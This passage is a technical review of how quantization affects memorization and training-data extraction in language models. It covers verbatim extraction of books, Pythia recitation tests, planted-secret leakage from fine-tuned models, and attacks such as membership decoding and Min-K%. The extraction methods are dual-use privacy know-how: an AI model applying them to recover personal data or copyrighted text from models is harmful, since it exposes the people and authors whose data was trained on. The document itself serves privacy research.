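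The larger ternary models learned the facts but then, by this measure, lost most of them late in training. The learning rate triggered this collapse. When the researchers held eight models that had not yet collapsed at a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0002, all eight collapsed. Returning three collapsed models to a safe rate did not restore them to their earlier level.

The standard schedule lowers the learning rate gradually and spends a long time in that range. A schedule that keeps the learning rate high and lowers it only in the last tenth of training passes through it quickly. This second schedule raised ternary capacity in the second-largest size from 0.16 to 0.41 bits per weight. With it, ternary models at the three larger sizes kept about a quarter of the 16-bit capacity. Kumar and colleagues' formula also predicts about a quarter, although they fitted it to models of 3 bits or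 more.

"Knowledge collapse" may be too strong a term. When the researchers examined 11 collapsed models token by token, the models still predicted names, cities, and the day and year of birth about as well as before. Only the prediction of the birth month had become worse. These ternary models had never learned the months, and they went from spreading probability across all twelve to assigning high probability to wrong ones.

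The scoring method counts those wrong guesses as lost knowledge. Guessing evenly among the twelve months gives a loss of 2.5 nats. In one collapsed model the loss was 9.1 nats, which subtracts about 9.5 bits per person from the model's score for all other facts. With 1.12 million people and 27.3 million weights, the penalty is 0.39 bits per weight, about as much as a ternary model that has not collapsed stores in total. Removing the month from the biographies prevented the collapse, and the method adapted from Morris and colleagues detected no loss of knowledge. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that the amount of knowledge actually lost is unsettled.

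The same caution applies to the models the researchers rounded after training. A rounded model that is confidently wrong about one kind of fact loses credit for other kinds it still predicts well, and they set negative totals to zero. The scores of 0 at 3 bits therefore don't prove that every fact is gone from the weights.

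## Extracting known training text from quantized models

To reproduce a passage word for word, a model must predict every token correctly, whereas it can state a fact in many wordings. Rounding the model's weights can change the predicted token wherever the top candidates had similar probabilities. Passages that researchers already know a model can reproduce are therefore a sensitive test of what quantization removes.

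### What makes a model memorize text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorization depends on model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and prompt length. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights, on passages from the Pile, the 825 GB public text collection used to train them. They prompted each model with the start of a passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

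A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The models reproduced passages that occurred hundreds of times in the Pile far more often than those that occurred only a few times. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. These shares are well above the typical rate because the researchers deliberately picked many heavily repeated passages. They estimated that at least 1% of the training data as a whole is extractable from this model.

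Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could produce some of these matches. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different dataset. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Even when a model's output matches its training data, the model may therefore have guessed the text rather than memorized the passage. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes Pythia 6.9B, another model trained on the Pile, expanding the medical abbreviation "SGOT" into "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase". The model could have learned that expansion from many medical texts.

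Short targets make it harder to distinguish extraction from ordinary prediction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it was trained on and 5,000 from articles written after training. With 10-token targets, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

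### Whole books in open-weight models

The best evidence of how much text a large open-weight model can memorize comes from tests on books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training.

The researchers moved through each book in steps of 10 characters. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, a method called probabilistic extraction. The probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so they could calculate it in one pass through the model instead of generating thousands of samples. The product shrinks quickly. If every token has a probability of 90%, the 50-token passage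 has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 attempts.

The table gives the share of each book that lies within a passage at or above a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
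|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

On average, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. It had memorized little of most books, such as *Sandman Slim*, but had memorized a few almost completely.

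The researchers then tried to recover *Harry Potter* in one run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and outputs the most probable one. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, with its own earlier output as the only context. Whenever it ended the text at the close of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. The output scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the 304-page book, and most of the differences were in formatting.

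Chance can't explain such results. When the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In the novel they examined most closely, no other passage had a probability of even a ten-trillionth of one percent.

A model can also memorize a passage that nobody could realistically extract. In the 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a later book by the same author. For 68.5% of the older book, the model gave the text a higher probability than any of the new book's own prose, which is evidence of memorization. But only 12.3% of the older book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. At the lowest probabilities that still counted as memorized, extracting a passage once would take longer than the age of the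 universe. A fall in extraction after quantization therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the text.

### The Pythia experiments

People who run a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B at home use quantized copies, because its 16-bit weights take up 140 GB. Sasi set out to measure how much memorized text such copies keep, and knew of no earlier study that had tracked verbatim extraction of text known to be memorized across bit widths. Earlier work had relied almost entirely on membership inference, and several of those studies found that scores fell after quantization.

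Sasi used three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Their training data is public, and so are lists of the training passages they reproduce. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues made these lists in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023). They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and recorded the sequences whose next 32 tokens greedy decoding reproduced exactly.

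Sasi drew a random sample from each model's list and repeated the test at five precisions: 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit, NF4 and FP4. All the published rates are multiples of 0.002, which suggests 500 passages per model. Sasi also wrote a separate round-to-nearest quantizer to check that the results did not depend on one software library. As a control, Sasi measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and text from the Pile, because a model that has stopped working also stops reproducing its training text.

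To compare the two kinds of loss, Sasi defined

*m* = extraction rate after quantization / extraction rate before,

*c* = perplexity before / perplexity after,

selectivity = ln *m* / ln *c*.

Both *m* and *c* equal 1 if quantization does no damage. A selectivity above 1 is supposed to mean that memorization falls faster than capability. For the 1-billion-weight model at NF4, the extraction rate fell from 0.830 to 0.596, so *m* is 0.718. Perplexity on the Pile rose from 7.58 to 7.90, so *c* is 0.959. The selectivity is ln 0.718 / ln 0.959, or −0.331 / −0.042, which is about 8. Using perplexity on Wikipedia articles instead gives a selectivity of about 7.

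| Model | Format | Listed passages recited | Extraction retained (*m*) | Capability retained (*c*) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 32-bit | 75.6% | 1 | 1 | – |
| | 8-bit | 73.4% | 0.971 | 0.983 | 1.7 |
| | NF4 | 29.4% | 0.389 | 0.708 | 2.7 |
| | FP4 | 17.6% | 0.233 | 0.578 | 2.7 |
| 410M | 32-bit | 83.4% | 1 | 1 | – |
| | 8-bit | 81.0% | 0.971 | 0.989 | 2.6 |
| | NF4 | 22.8% | 0.273 | 0.579 | 2.4 |
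| | 4-bit round-to-nearest | 17.6% | 0.211 | 0.480 | 2.1 |
| | FP4 | 13.2% | 0.158 | 0.431 | 2.2 |
| 1B | 16-bit | 83.0% | 1 | 1 | – |
| | 8-bit | 82.6% | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.5 |
| | NF4 | 59.6% | 0.718 | 0.959 | 8.0 |
| | 4-bit round-to-nearest | 49.8% | 0.600 | 0.910 | 5.4 |
| | FP4 | 46.0% | 0.554 | 0.911 | 6.3 |

Moving from 32 to 16 bits changed the two smaller models' extraction rates by about 1 percentage point. At 8 bits, the losses were still too small for the selectivity to mean much. The largest model's ratio of 1.5 comes from a difference of about two passages.

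Sasi concluded that quantization is a "selective forgetter", which removes memorized text faster than it reduces capability. Sasi suggests this is because exact recitation depends on finely tuned weights, while general ability is spread more redundantly across the model. But Sasi also concluded that quantization is not a privacy defence. The largest model kept 96% of its capability at NF4 and still recited 72% of what it had recited before quantization, and Sasi expects bigger models to keep even more.

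### Whole passages compared with single tokens

The evidence is stronger for the second conclusion than for the first. The calculations that follow all start from figures published in Sasi's paper, but do not themselves appear in it.

The selectivity ratio compares a measure of whole passages with an average over single tokens. If token errors are independent, the 71.8% survival rate for passages corresponds to 0.718^(1/32), or 99.0%, per token, a loss of 1%. The capability figure of 0.959 is already a per-token average and represents a loss of 4%.

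Compounding the capability figure gives the same result. A value of 0.959 means that the typical token of ordinary text kept 95.9% of its probability, so a 32-token passage kept 0.959³², or about 26%. On this scale, the selectivity of 8 becomes 8/32, or 0.25. Dividing by 32 brings every selectivity in the table below 1, which by Sasi's criterion would mean that models lose capability first.

That reversal may also be an artifact of comparing two different measures. Greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first, so a memorized token can lose much of its probability without changing the output, while perplexity reflects the whole loss. A fair comparison would apply one measure to both kinds of text, such as by calculating the perplexity of the memorized passages before and after quantization. Until someone does that, the ratio can't show which kind of loss is faster.

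Sasi's data contain some evidence of damage beyond a few scattered errors. In the 410-million-weight model, NF4 reduced the average run of correct tokens at the start of the target from about 28 to about 12. If errors had been equally likely at every token, a survival rate of 22.8% would imply an average run of about 16. The shorter run suggests that the model made errors almost immediately in some passages.

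Research on training also offers some support for the idea that recitation is fragile. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's loss on a passage responds to changes in the weights. In Pythia 1B, the response was largest for memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data. Memorized passages with fewer occurrences were less sensitive late in training. If the same holds for rounding, quantization would have the largest effect on the most repeated passages. This is untested, and rounding errors are closer to random than training updates, which push weights in particular directions.

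### How the passages were chosen

The test includes only passages that the unquantized model recited. Quantization can make the model fail on some of them. It can also make the model recite a passage that it previously missed by one token, but the test doesn't count that gain. Almost any disturbance to the model would therefore lower the count, even if the total amount of recitable text stayed the same. Perplexity doesn't have this bias because it averages gains and losses over ordinary text.

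Changes much smaller than quantization can also stop a model from reciting a passage exactly. At full precision, Sasi's models recited only 76% to 83% of the listed passages, although each was listed because a full-precision model had recited it. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce about 10% to 20% of the passages they drew from these lists. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and the researchers suspect the cause was tiny numerical differences between computers and software. They question whether an exact match over 32 tokens is a robust definition of memorization.

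Sasi compares each quantized model with the rate measured at full precision, which removes most of this loss from the comparison. With this baseline, a few of the failed passages could also return by chance. But the failures show how many listed passages depend on a very narrow lead. For the largest model, they lowered the rate by 17 percentage points before quantization, and NF4 lowered it by a further 23.

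A better design would sample passages from the training data at random, or by how often they repeat, and count both those the model stops reproducing after quantization and those it starts reproducing. Planted records also avoid the problem, because researchers choose them before training. Kapelinski and Kreutz used planted records to compare 4-bit methods.

### Model size and the damage done by quantization

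The shares of extraction that survived NF4 quantization were 0.39, 0.27 and 0.72, in order of model size. Three models are weak evidence of a trend with size, especially since the middle one has the lowest share. With about 500 passages per model, that dip is too large to be sampling error. It also appears under FP4, where the shares were 0.23, 0.16 and 0.55.

The models also recited different passages. Biderman and colleagues found that the 160-million-weight Pythia model had memorized 29% of the passages that the 12-billion-weight model had, while the 1-billion-weight model had memorized 51%. The larger models' lists therefore probably contain many passages that the smallest model had not memorized. Isolating the effect of size would require testing the same passages in all three models.

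Loss of general capability is a better predictor of retained extraction than model size. Across the eight 4-bit results in the table, retained extraction rises with retained capability, except in one pair with practically equal capability. In that pair, the largest model kept 91% of its capability under both round-to-nearest and FP4, but 60% of its extraction under the first and 55% under the second. Models of different sizes also retain similar shares of extraction when they lose the same share of capability. The 160-million-weight model at FP4 and the 410-million-weight model at NF4 both kept 58% of their capability, and they kept 23% and 27% of their extraction, respectively.

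This pattern supports Sasi's warning about privacy without relying on the size trend. Large models usually lose little capability at 4 bits under a good method, so they probably also keep most of the text they have memorized. However, this inference extrapolates from one model family, with at most a billion weights, to models up to a hundred times larger. Sasi also did not test any method that uses calibration text, such as AWQ or GPTQ.

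### Memorized text that an exact match misses

Greedy decoding produces only one output, and the exact-match test accepts only one string, so using them together misses some memorized text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, illustrate this with Llama 1 13B and a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding gave a slightly different wording, so the standard test recorded a failure. Yet the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, or about one in seven sampled outputs. Continuations within five token insertions, deletions or replacements of the original had a combined probability of at least 71.6%.

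Adding up the probabilities of all near matches directly is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token texts differ from a given passage by two replacements or fewer. The researchers therefore search for the likely ones. At each step, their program extends every text it is tracking with each of the 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. After the last token, it has up to 800 complete continuations, each with an exact probability, and it adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of near matches, because the program may have discarded some of them. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, while a reliable estimate from random sampling can require about 100,000.

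The researchers applied four versions of the test to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, with 50-token targets.

| What counts as extraction | Exact text only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matching text has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test (upper left cell) found less than a quarter as many matches as the broadest test. Match rates on articles written after training stayed near zero, so the looser rule alone does not explain the extra matches.

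In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable only when near matches were allowed. For 80% of them, repeating the prompt would never produce the exact text, which had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 candidates. The differences were often trivial, such as a space after a dash. Llama 2 7B had only 76 passages of this kind, so exact matching misses more in larger models.

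The seriousness of a near match depends on which token is wrong. A changed space in a novel makes no difference, but in personal data the one wrong token may be the only one that matters. Biderman and colleagues suggest scoring a match by the share of tokens in the right position, and one of their invented examples scores 0.7 even though the model has turned Jane Doe into John Doe.

### When a quantized model drifts by one token

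Quantization is likely to produce errors that the standard test, which uses greedy decoding, handles badly. Suppose a full-precision model gives the correct token a probability of 99% at 31 positions of a 32-token passage. At the remaining position, the correct token has a probability of 55% and another token has 45%. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage. If rounding swaps those two probabilities and changes nothing else, greedy decoding fails every time, and the test records the passage as lost. But a user who samples from the model's probabilities would get the exact text in 40% of attempts before quantization and 33% afterwards.

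A passage can remain extractable after several such reversals. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 50-token passage with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the model's first choice at up to nine positions, whereas the standard test allows no departures. Each token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the passage's probability below 0.1%.

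A model may also continue with the original text after a wrong token, such as "Mom" for "Mum". Sasi's average counts correct tokens only up to the first error, so it doesn't measure how often this happened.

An attacker can try to correct such errors during generation. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri first measured how many passages a model can almost recite. They gave Pythia 6.9B the true text up to each position and counted the target tokens it did not rank first. Across 7,000 training passages with 10-token targets, it ranked all ten tokens first in 10.5% of cases and missed one or two in another 18.7%. Some of these near misses must reflect ordinary prediction rather than memorization, because short targets also produced false matches on Wikipedia.

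Their attack, called membership decoding, compares the target model with a small reference model that has memorized less. At each step it considers the target model's 20 most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest score,

score = 2*p* / (1.5*r* + 0.5),

where *p* is the token's probability in the target model and *r* its probability in the reference model. A common word might have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, and the memorized word 0.40 and 0.05. Greedy decoding would choose the common word. The scores are 0.71 for the common word and 1.39 for the memorized one, so the attack chooses the memorized word.

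The attack recovered only a small part of the hidden text. With Pythia 6.9B, it completed 9.1% of the targets with one wrong token and 0.2% of those with two. It also failed on 13% of the targets that greedy decoding would have reproduced. By a rough calculation from these averages, the attack recovers 9.9% of all passages, slightly less than the 10.5% for greedy decoding alone, so an attacker would do best to run both. The attack needs token probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model can read directly.

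For quantized models, the simpler methods are probably the greater concern. At NF4, the largest Pythia model no longer recited 28% of the passages it had recited at full precision, but random sampling or a test that accepts near matches would still recover an unknown number of them. More than 72% of the originally recited text is therefore probably still extractable. However, a broader test would also find more text in the full-precision model, so the retained share could rise or fall. Sasi lists probabilistic extraction among the methods that may respond differently to quantization. Running it on both the full-precision and quantized models, with unseen passages as a control, would show how much of the apparent forgetting is real.

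## Planted records in models that are fine-tuned and then quantized

Researchers can avoid the selection bias of the Pythia tests by planting their own records, called canaries, in the training data. They invent a secret, insert it a known number of times, and later check whether the model reproduces it. Because the secret is random, a match is almost certainly memorization and not a lucky guess.

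The method suits a common situation in which a company fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it further) on its own emails or customer records, then quantizes it to run on its own machines. Anyone who can prompt that model might then recover part of that data.

### Exposure and the first 8-bit test

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They calculated the probability the model gave to the sentence with each possible nine-digit number. The planted number ranked first among a billion candidates, and the next most likely numbers were slight variations of it.

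They turned the rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

With a billion candidates, the number ranked first has an exposure of 29.9 and the one ranked 1,000th has an exposure of 19.9. A number that the model has never seen would typically rank in the middle, which gives an exposure of 1.

A secret can have the highest possible exposure and still not appear in the model's normal output. In this experiment, the planted number began with 2, but the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have gone wrong at the first digit. A search that always extends the most probable partial number needed about 100,000 queries to find a memorized nine-digit number, compared with a billion to try every possible number.

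Carlini and colleagues also rounded the model's 32-bit weights to 8 bits. The loss on unseen text rose only from 1.18 to 1.19, and the planted number still ranked first and could be extracted. That model had just 600,000 weights and an older design, but *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) also reports that 8-bit quantization barely changed how much fine-tuning data an attack recovered from models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

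### Extraction from five fine-tuned models

Kapelinski and Kreutz tested whether the choice of 4-bit method matters. Their training data contained 3,000 real emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal mail US regulators released during an investigation. They added 100 invented business emails, all built from one template with a random 10-character reference number, a 12-digit account number and a date. They split the invented emails into four groups of 25 and repeated each email 3, 10, 30 or 100 times, depending on its group.

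They fine-tuned five models on this data and made several quantized copies of each. To test a copy, they gave it an invented email up to the words "Confidential reference number:" and let it continue by greedy decoding. The table shows how often the copies produced the correct reference number when fine-tuning had updated every weight.

| Model | Training runs | bf16 | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
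| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 26.6% | 23.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 30.3% | 29.3% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |

AWQ leaked least in every model. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B leaked exactly the same records as the bf16 original, which shows that the two software packages used in the study give comparable results. The difference between AWQ and Q4_K_M appeared in all five of this model's training runs and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences at 3 and 7 billion weights are also larger than the sampling error from 100 records, but the researchers trained these models only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

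To check for secrets that greedy decoding missed, Kapelinski and Kreutz sampled up to 100 continuations per record in one run. The AWQ copy still produced at most 1 of the 100 secrets, compared with 30 for bf16. A hundred attempts would probably reveal a secret with a 2% chance of appearing each time, but would usually miss one with a 0.1% chance. They did not measure exposure in the quantized copies, so some secrets may still rank among the most likely of all possible reference numbers.

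### How the planting affects the leak rate

The rate of about 30% at full precision depends heavily on the design of the experiment. The training data contained 25 × (3 + 10 + 30 + 100) = 3,575 planted emails, more than the 3,000 real ones. Training went through the data five times, so the models saw each of the most repeated secrets 500 times.

Frequently repeated records can also make rarer ones easier to recover. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in the fine-tuning data of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When every code appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.4. When they mixed codes with different numbers of repetitions, the codes that appeared four times reached the maximum of 13.3. Timing also mattered in a smaller model, where moving a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training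 to the last fifth raised median exposure from 3.3 to 6.8.

The surrounding text had the largest effect. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances if the input already contained the code and the model only had to copy it into its answer. If the code was hidden from the input, 16 appearances were enough for exposure to reach its maximum. Kapelinski and Kreutz's template does not reveal the reference number in advance, so their design favours memorization. A company that trains a model to rewrite emails, where any account number is already in the input, might see much less memorization.

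These effects make the absolute leak rates a poor guide to leak rates on other datasets. They matter less for the comparison between formats, because every quantized copy in a run came from the same fine-tuned model. But the difference between formats could be larger or smaller for records that a model has memorized more weakly.

### Calibration text, bits and group size

AWQ and GPTQ use calibration text to decide how to round, while the Q4_K_M files in this study were made without it. In three runs on Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ also leaked no secrets, while Q4_K_M leaked 5.3% of them and bf16 leaked 30.3%. Kapelinski and Kreutz conclude that the use of calibration text, not the number of bits, determines how much a 4-bit model leaks.

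The default AWQ format uses fewer bits than Q4_K_M, which could explain the difference. The study tested this with AWQ copies that have smaller groups of weights and take more storage. All the results below come from one training run of Llama-3.2-1B.

| Format | Approximate bits per weight | Secrets extracted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ, groups of 128 (default) | 4.25 | 0 |
| AWQ, groups of 64 | 4.5 | 0 |
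| Q4_K_M | 4.7 | 6 |
| AWQ, groups of 32 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 25 |

A straight line between the two k-quant results predicts about 13 extracted secrets at 5.0 bits per weight, whereas AWQ leaked 4. This suggests that AWQ leaks less even with the same storage, but the evidence is weak. The prediction assumes that Q4_K_M uses 4.7 bits. Using the 4.89 bits measured for Llama-3.1-8B instead lowers it to about 9, and with 100 records the difference between 4 and 9 could be chance.

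Group size may also explain part of the larger gap between AWQ and Q4_K_M at default settings. AWQ's default groups of 128 have coarser steps than the groups of 32 that Q4_K_M uses in most of its matrices. With groups of 32, AWQ leaked 4 secrets, close to the 6 that Q4_K_M leaked. GPTQ also used groups of 128.

The experiment did not include a 4-bit copy made by round-to-nearest with groups of 128 and no calibration text. If such a copy also leaked nothing, calibration would not be needed to explain the result. An earlier study compared round-to-nearest with AWQ and GPTQ and found no difference, but its models had gone through unlearning.

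Kapelinski and Kreutz also varied AWQ's calibration text, using Wikipedia articles, Enron emails, the planted emails themselves, and a half-and-half mixture that included planted emails. All four copies leaked 0 of 100 secrets, even with six sampled continuations per record. AWQ therefore doesn't suppress the secrets simply because the calibration text leaves them out. But because every result was zero, the test couldn't show whether the choice of text has a smaller effect. Repeating it with groups of 32, or on the 7-billion-weight model, would be more informative because AWQ leaks some secrets in both settings.

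### When a rounding error changes the next token

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Rounding the weights changes all of these scores. Let *L*(a) and *L*(b) be the original scores of the first choice and the runner-up, and *d*(a) and *d*(b) the changes caused by rounding. The runner-up overtakes the first choice when

*d*(b) − *d*(a) > *L*(a) − *L*(b).

Rounding changes the output only if it raises the runner-up's score, relative to the first choice's, by more than the first choice's original lead. Suppose the correct digit scores 10.0 and another digit scores 9.1, a lead of 0.9. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.5, the gap shifts by 1.1 and the output changes. If rounding raises both scores by 5, the lead and the output stay the same.

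A lead of 0.9 corresponds to probabilities of 71% and 29% when only two tokens are plausible. In the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the first choice also had an average probability of 71% right after the phrase that introduces a secret. Within the template's fixed wording, it averaged about 99.98%, which requires a lead of at least 8.5. Kapelinski and Kreutz measured how often quantization changed the model's first choice at each kind of position.

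| Position | Average probability of first choice before quantization | Changed by AWQ | Changed by Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a planted secret | 71% | 78% | 48% |
| Fixed wording of the template | 99.98% or more | 0% | 0.3% |
| Email not used in training | 55% | 30% | 17% |

A moderate difference in token error rates can become a large difference in how many secrets survive quantization intact. If each token in a five-token secret independently had a 52% chance of surviving Q4_K_M and a 22% chance of surviving AWQ, about 4% of secrets would survive Q4_K_M and 0.05% would survive AWQ. This is a simplification, because real token errors are correlated.

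The rates in the first row may overstate the damage to memorized secrets. They cover 300 positions, which matches 100 records in each of three runs. If these include every planted record, about 70% of the positions belong to secrets that even the bf16 model could not reproduce.

Other experiments confirm that the tokens that change are those with a small lead. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models in bf16 and fp16. TinyLlama, a small model, produced different outputs for 59 of 100 mathematics prompts. The average lead was 0.039 where the outputs diverged and 5.733 at comparable points where they agreed, although the numerical error inside the model was about the same size at both.

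*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested a Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5-7B with and without reuse of stored intermediate results, which slightly changes the arithmetic. The token changed at 20 of 246 positions with a lead between 0.3 and 1, at 4 of 629 with a lead between 1 and 3, and at none of the 8,038 with a larger lead. Neither experiment compares a 4-bit model with its original. The errors can be much larger in that comparison, so a lead of 3 may not be enough to keep the token from changing.

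### Why secrets change more often than ordinary text

The model was less certain about unseen emails than about the planted secrets, yet quantization changed fewer of its predictions in the emails, so a small lead can't be the whole explanation. Kapelinski and Kreutz found that the rounding error was more than twice as large at the start of a secret as in an unseen email, and that it fell more heavily on the score of the memorized token. The cosine measuring this alignment was 0.0094 for AWQ and 0.0064 for Q4_K_M, compared with 0.0028 for an error in a random direction and less than 0.002 in unseen emails.

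The size of the error seems to matter more than its direction, since random noise of the same size changed 73% to 88% as many tokens as the real rounding error did. The alignment figure is also indirect evidence, because it covers only the first choice, while whether a token changes depends on the difference between two tokens.

They also checked whether quantization erases what the model learned in fine-tuning. GPTQ preserved the changes to the weights almost completely, with a median of 1.02 times their original size, but the GPTQ copy still output no secrets. In this case, the cause was the combined effect of many rounding errors on the scores.

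Their explanation for the role of calibration is less convincing. They propose that secrets depend on channels that the calibration text leaves inactive. If so, calibrating on the planted emails should have activated those channels and restored some secrets, but it restored none.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They can then merge the additional weights into the original ones. Kapelinski and Kreutz used LoRA on three of their models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights. In bf16, these models leaked 23% to 28% of the secrets, only slightly less than after full fine-tuning. At 4 bits, neither the AWQ nor the Q4_K_M copies leaked any.

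LoRA changed each weight by about 0.00016 on average, compared with 0.00036 to 0.0009 for full fine-tuning. Many of the LoRA changes probably disappear in 4-bit rounding, like the change from 0.031 to 0.036 in the four-weight example. Two other results support this explanation. With the finer Q5_K_M format, the 3-billion-weight model still leaked 9% of the secrets. When the researchers made the changes larger by raising the LoRA learning rate tenfold, leakage was 25% with Q4_K_M and 7% with AWQ.

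Studies disagree on how much LoRA reduces memorization before quantization. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found much less memorization with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, counting similar text as well as exact copies. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization* (2025) reports that LoRA reduced memorization of planted medical records by up to a factor of 10 when several parties trained a model together without sharing their data. But in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), models trained with LoRA for 20 epochs (passes through the data) memorized personal identifiers about as much as models trained without it. Long training or a high learning rate can evidently cancel the benefit, so a developer can't assume that a LoRA model is safe to quantize and share.

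### The cost in accuracy

AWQ did not measurably change Llama-3.2-1B's scores on grade-school science questions or on a test of ambiguous pronouns. The model's score on HellaSwag, which asks it to choose the plausible ending of an everyday scene, fell from 47.8 to 45.6, a drop of more than four standard errors.

| Model and format | Rise in perplexity on Enron email | Rise in perplexity on Wikipedia |
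|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q4_K_M | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 12.3% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 0.2% | 4.4% |

At 1 billion weights, the AWQ copy was more damaged overall than the Q4_K_M copy, which may help explain why it also leaked less. The Pythia results showed the same pattern.

General damage to the model explains less of the drop in extraction at 7 billion weights, where AWQ cut the rate from 30% to 6% with little effect on perplexity. Kapelinski and Kreutz say the protection comes with almost no loss of quality at this size. That is true for email, but perplexity rose more on Wikipedia text. They did not measure the perplexity of Q4_K_M on the two larger models, so it is unknown whether models of those sizes leak less with AWQ for the same loss of quality.

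### Membership inference on the same models

The AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B recited no secrets. Kapelinski and Kreutz used the Min-K% attack to test whether an attacker could still tell that the planted emails were in its training data. The attack easily distinguished the planted emails from synthetic text written to differ from the training data, with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC was 0.22, far below chance, when the comparison text was real Enron emails that the model had not seen.

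The average log-probabilities in the AWQ copy explain the contradiction. The planted emails scored −6.12, higher than the synthetic text (−9.15) but lower than the unseen Enron emails (−3.49). The attack treats higher scores as a sign of training data, so on the same model it picks out the planted emails in the first comparison and the unseen Enron emails in the second.

An AUC of 0.22 doesn't prove that the model is safe, because an attacker who reversed the rule would reach 0.78. But the 0.78 might show only that random codes are harder to predict than ordinary prose. A better test would compare the planted emails with new ones from the same template but with different random numbers, as the exposure metric does, so that the only difference is whether the model saw them in training.

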